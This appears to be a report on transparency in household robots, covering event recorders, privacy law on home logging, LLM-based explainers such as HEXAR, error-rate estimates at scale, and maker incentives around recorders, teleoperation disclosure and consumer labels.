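The investigators were much less certain about the scuffle. The log showed no arm movement at the time, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed his colleague, but a fault that day had stopped the recorder from capturing data from the muscle sensors. The fault inadvertently showed that recorders need to log their own gaps. A row of zeros could also mean either that the robot was not working or that the recorder was broken, so the investigators recommended a regular "heartbeat" entry to confirm that the robot was on and working.

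The investigators found the muscle and control data hard to understand and asked for a tool to plot or replay it. This log had only 12 readings per second, from a device that moves two elbows. Owners could hardly be expected to read a humanoid's log, so a recorder can supply the facts for an explanation but can't replace one. The investigators also thought that reading the log before interviewing the witnesses would have led to better questions, but warned that logs are persuasive and incomplete.

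One staged accident with two investigators can't show how often recorders help. The exoskeleton's fault was also very simple and appeared in the log as a row of zeros. If a vision-language-action model (VLA) skipped a cup, its log would contain no such row.

### The recorder in the kitchen

Unlike an aircraft recorder, a robot's recorder might film a family at dinner, because the designers want it to store everything the robot acts on, which can include voices and pictures, according to The Next Web (2022). Robot engineers commonly keep complete sensor recordings to find faults, and CMS describes these as a comprehensive record of the place where the robot works. Even without a colour camera, a map of the rooms shows how people live, and a laser scan can reveal someone's build and walk.

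The GDPR allows companies to keep personal data only as long as they need it. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) points out that logging counts as data processing under that law, so logs need limits and expiry dates. In 2022, Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation for logging too much information about people's requests to have data deleted. Companies also feel pressure to keep records. *Accountability Capture* (2025) quotes a respondent to its survey on record-keeping for AI systems who believed that privacy law and other regulations "require endless retention of business activity records".

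The GDPR exempts purely personal use at home, but CMS explains that this exemption covers only the owner. If the robot sends data to the maker's servers, the maker is usually responsible for it. A log that stays on the robot should therefore cause the maker fewer legal problems, but it wouldn't make the household's data entirely private. Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer interviewed by TechRadar, warns that data people think of as private may be obtained through a search warrant, a subpoena or hacking.

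German case law on dashboard cameras suggests a compromise. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice held that drivers may not record permanently without cause, but that short recordings tied to an incident may be justified. CMS applies this to robots and recommends ring buffers, which continually overwrite old data. The draft recorder already works this way, but its memory size determines how far back the recordings go, so a maker who fitted a bigger card would extend the surveillance. A time limit based on need would be better. For example, the robot could hold ten minutes of pictures and save them only if something breaks or someone presses a button.

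Written entries could be kept longer than pictures. CMS gives the example of a sensor that passes on only "Person two metres away, evasive manoeuvre initiated" and discards the picture. A home robot could similarly store "cup on table, full, left because of rule" and answer the owner's question the next morning. But if the robot misidentified an empty cup as full, the entry would repeat the mistake, and there would be no picture to check it against.

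This compromise suits modular robots, which produce such entries anyway. A VLA may produce no readable account of its decision, so its maker would have to keep the pictures to have any chance of working out what caused a fault. That would mean storing a more detailed record of life in the household.

### What an explainer needs in a real product

HEXAR, the system that chooses one specialised explainer per question, is a useful model because it can be added to a finished robot. Love and colleagues had the explainers read the messages that the robot's modules already send each other, so the maker doesn't have to rewrite the modules. One of the lead developers works at PAL Robotics, which makes the robot they used, so at least one manufacturer has taken part in this research. But an explainer can only report what is in the modules' messages. If the camera software doesn't include its uncertainty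 about a glass in those messages, the maker will still have to change that software.

A common format would make this easier. Each module would need to report, at a minimum, the time, its decision, the reason for it, and whether it succeeded. The modules' clocks also have to match, because HEXAR gives each explainer a period to examine. If the navigation clock is ten seconds slow, the explainer may identify an obstacle the robot had already passed as the cause.

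One requirement for the recorder conflicts with letting the explainer read from it. The draft standard requires data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't affect the robot's behaviour. It also lists answering "Why did you just do that?" as a benefit, but according to a footnote, a robot that read its own recorder would break the one-way rule. A maker could avoid this by giving the explainer a separate copy of the data and leaving the recorder sealed.

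The explainer can run on the robot or on a server. HEXAR's language model has 14 billion parameters, which take up about 7 GB if compressed to four bits each, and it ran on a consumer graphics card with 12 GB of memory. NEO's onboard computer seems powerful enough to run a model of this size, although it also has to control the robot and handle conversations. A cheap robot vacuum would need a server or a set of fixed messages. Servers can run larger models, but they receive the household's log, and they can't send an explanation when the robot has stopped because the Wi-Fi failed.

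Makers would also have to test the robot's explanations. Love and colleagues judged 180 of HEXAR's answers, all of them text. A maker who repeated this in five languages after monthly updates would have to judge 10,800 answers a year, and testing speech or screens would add to that. Updates are central to how 1X sells NEO, which "grows in abilities with every software update", according to Jang and colleagues. The explainer could make new mistakes with each ability added.

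Even if a maker used a fresh set of 180 questions before and after an update, accuracy would have to fall from 93% to about 84% for the test to detect the change reliably. Detecting a fall of one percentage point would take about 11,000 answers from each version. Replaying the same recorded incidents through both versions detects smaller changes and is much cheaper, and Love and colleagues have already tested their explainers on recordings. But if an update changes what the robot does, the old recordings no longer cover its behaviour, and the maker has to record new ones.

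### Seven thousand faulty answers a day

A small error rate becomes a large number of errors once a robot sells well. If N robots each answer q questions a day with accuracy a, the number of faulty answers is

N × q × (1 − a)

If 100,000 robots each answered one question a day with HEXAR's accuracy of 93%, they would give 7,000 faulty answers a day (100,000 × 0.07), or more than 2.5 million a year.

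| Accuracy | Faulty answers a day, 100,000 robots | Average time between faulty answers for one owner |
|---|---|---|
| 66% (one model reading all the logs) | 34,000 | 3 days |
| 93% (HEXAR) | 7,000 | 2 weeks |
| 99% | 1,000 | 3 months |
| 99.9% | 100 | Nearly 3 years |

If errors occurred independently, nearly nine in ten owners would get at least one faulty answer in their first month at 93%. The 7,000 is a rough estimate. With 180 test answers, the true figure could be between about 4,000 and 12,000 from chance alone, and the test covered one robot in one apartment. Most of the test situations were deliberately staged failures, whereas owners will ask many easier questions, such as whether the robot has finished.

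Most faulty answers will do little harm. An owner who is told that the plan was wrong, when the robot was only plugged in, wastes a few minutes. But if one faulty answer in a hundred led someone to act unsafely, such as by reaching towards an arm that was about to move, there would be 70 unsafe acts a day. Makers should therefore set a much higher standard for answers about movement, heat and medicine than for answers about low-risk subjects such as pizza, and have the robot say "I don't know" more readily there.

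The robots will also share errors, because they all run the same software. If the planner's explainer wrongly reports a fault whenever the robot is charging, every owner in that situation will get the same false explanation. A single correction can fix the error on every robot, but the maker has to learn about it first, and owners can't report a false answer that sounds right. The maker could find more of these errors by checking a sample of answers against the robots' logs, but would need permission to see the logs.

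### Why a maker might build it or wait

The maker's engineers would probably benefit first. Winfield and colleagues expect recorder data to help with debugging and improving robots. A technician who can see that the camera missed the cup, for example, won't waste time replacing the gripper. Transparency could also prevent some support calls, such as when an owner learns that the robot is plugged in.

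Faulty answers could cause support calls as well as prevent them. At 93% accuracy, the explainer gives about 13 accurate answers for every faulty one, so it would still reduce calls unless a faulty answer were more than about 13 times as likely to cause a call as an accurate answer is to prevent one. A maker could measure the net effect by switching the explainer on for a random half of its robots and comparing support calls, returns, repair times and injuries over a few months.

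The case for waiting to add transparency is strongest for cheap robots, where computing is a large part of the cost, and for companies still struggling to make their robots work. Researchers have had similar priorities. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety and paid less attention to standards and to social and ethical questions.

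Detailed logs might also reveal to competitors how a robot plans. The draft standard partly avoids this by letting each maker decide what its numeric decision codes mean. An entry such as "decision 20" then reveals little, but an investigator would need the maker's help to read it. Requiring makers to give investigators the list of codes in confidence would still protect most of the secret.

Concern about liability could lead a company to include a recorder or to leave it out. In the staged accident, the manager blamed Paul's state of mind, but the log showed that the exoskeleton had lost power. A manufacturer's lawyers might prefer not to have such a log. In another case, a log could show that the robot worked properly and the user ignored a warning. CMS lists preserving evidence for product liability cases as a legitimate reason to keep records. A company that trusts its robot has more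 to gain from a recorder than one that doesn't, so if recorders are voluntary, they may be missing from the robots where they would be most useful.

Admitting to teleoperation is awkward for a company that markets its robots as autonomous. TechRadar told its WhatsApp followers that a human could control NEO remotely and asked how they felt about a robot learning from data collected in their homes. Of the 870 who answered, 340 called it awful and a breach of privacy, and 48 were happy to let it train there. The largest group, 409 people, were unsure but thought a housekeeping robot would be awesome. The poll is weak evidence about sales because respondents were self-selected and few were likely to spend $20,000 on a robot.

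An opinion piece in The Robot Report argues that 1X should make remote work its main product, with workers cleaning homes and hotels through the robot, and disclose when they are in control. This would remove the incentive to hide the workers. 1X has already disclosed that it uses remote operators and still offers the robot for sale, which suggests that openness needn't prevent a launch. That openness will be tested when a competitor implies that its own robot needs no operators.

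### Open components, buyers and labels

A shared open component would reduce the cost for small companies. Winfield and colleagues planned a free library of recorder software to accompany their draft, and something like HEXAR could supply the explainers. Makers could also share the tests, which may be more useful than sharing the code because someone has to judge so many answers. But a lower cost doesn't give a company that would rather not have a log a reason to adopt one, and because so many fields are optional, a company could adopt the recorder and leave it almost empty.

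Large buyers can insist on more transparency. A hospital could refuse any robot that doesn't log its decisions, the reasons for them and who was in control, and could ask for accuracy results after each update. It could use the IEEE 7001 levels as a starting point. German employers already face similar demands from their own staff. According to CMS, if a robot can monitor employees' behaviour, the works council that represents them has a legal say in its introduction. The resulting agreement can limit who sees the data and set when the company deletes it.

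Families have no such bargaining power. They might still benefit if a maker sells to both hospitals and homes and its models share software, because software written for one model then costs little to copy to the other. But the company could still reserve the better log for customers who pay more.

If neither cheap components nor large buyers are enough, lawmakers can require recorders. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) reports that the EU has required them in cars since July 2022. Cars are an easier case because they operate mostly on public roads. A rule for home robots would have to specify both what the recorder must keep and what it must not.

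Labels could help families compare robots in a shop. *Humanoid Factors* lists what a maker should specify at a minimum, including what personal data the robot stores, where and for how long, whether the company uses the data for training, and how it protects the data. For transparency, a label should also show whether the robot can explain its past actions from a log, and how much of its work remote operators do. A buyer would learn far more from a figure such as "operators controlled this model for 60% of its working time last month" than from the word "autonomous", and the maker should already have the data to calculate it.

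A printed label would soon be out of date, since a single update could halve that percentage or change what the robot records. A code on the box could link to current figures, and the owner's app could show the same figures for their own robot. Someone outside the company would need to check the figures against a sample of logs, which is only possible if the logs record who was in control.
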